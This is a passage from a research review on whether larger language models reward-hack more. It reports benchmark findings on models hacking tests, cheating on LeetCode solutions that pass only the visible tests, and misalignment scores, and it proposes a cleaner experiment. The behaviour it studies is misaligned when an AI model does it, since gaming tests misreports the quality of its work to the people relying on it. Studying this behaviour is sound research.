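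There is even less evidence on how size relates to general reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares the hacking rates of released models with how many programming problems they solve. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. However, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on problems with ambiguous instructions. *EvilGenie* warns that hacking may have moved to problems harder than those in the benchmark rather than become rarer. Capability is also different from size, and *EvilGenie* did not train these models to hack, so the rates do not measure generalization from a known exploit.

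In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat at an arithmetic game also cheated in 10% to 14% of their LeetCode solutions that passed the visible tests. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a trend with size. Golechha and colleagues compared Olmo-7B with Olmo-32B after reinforcement learning, but they measured misalignment. The larger model scored higher on misalignment in only one of their two settings.

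A better test would repeat EleutherAI's experiment on several sizes of one model family, with and without a request to look for exploits. This would help separate a larger model's greater ability to hack from any greater inclination to do so.
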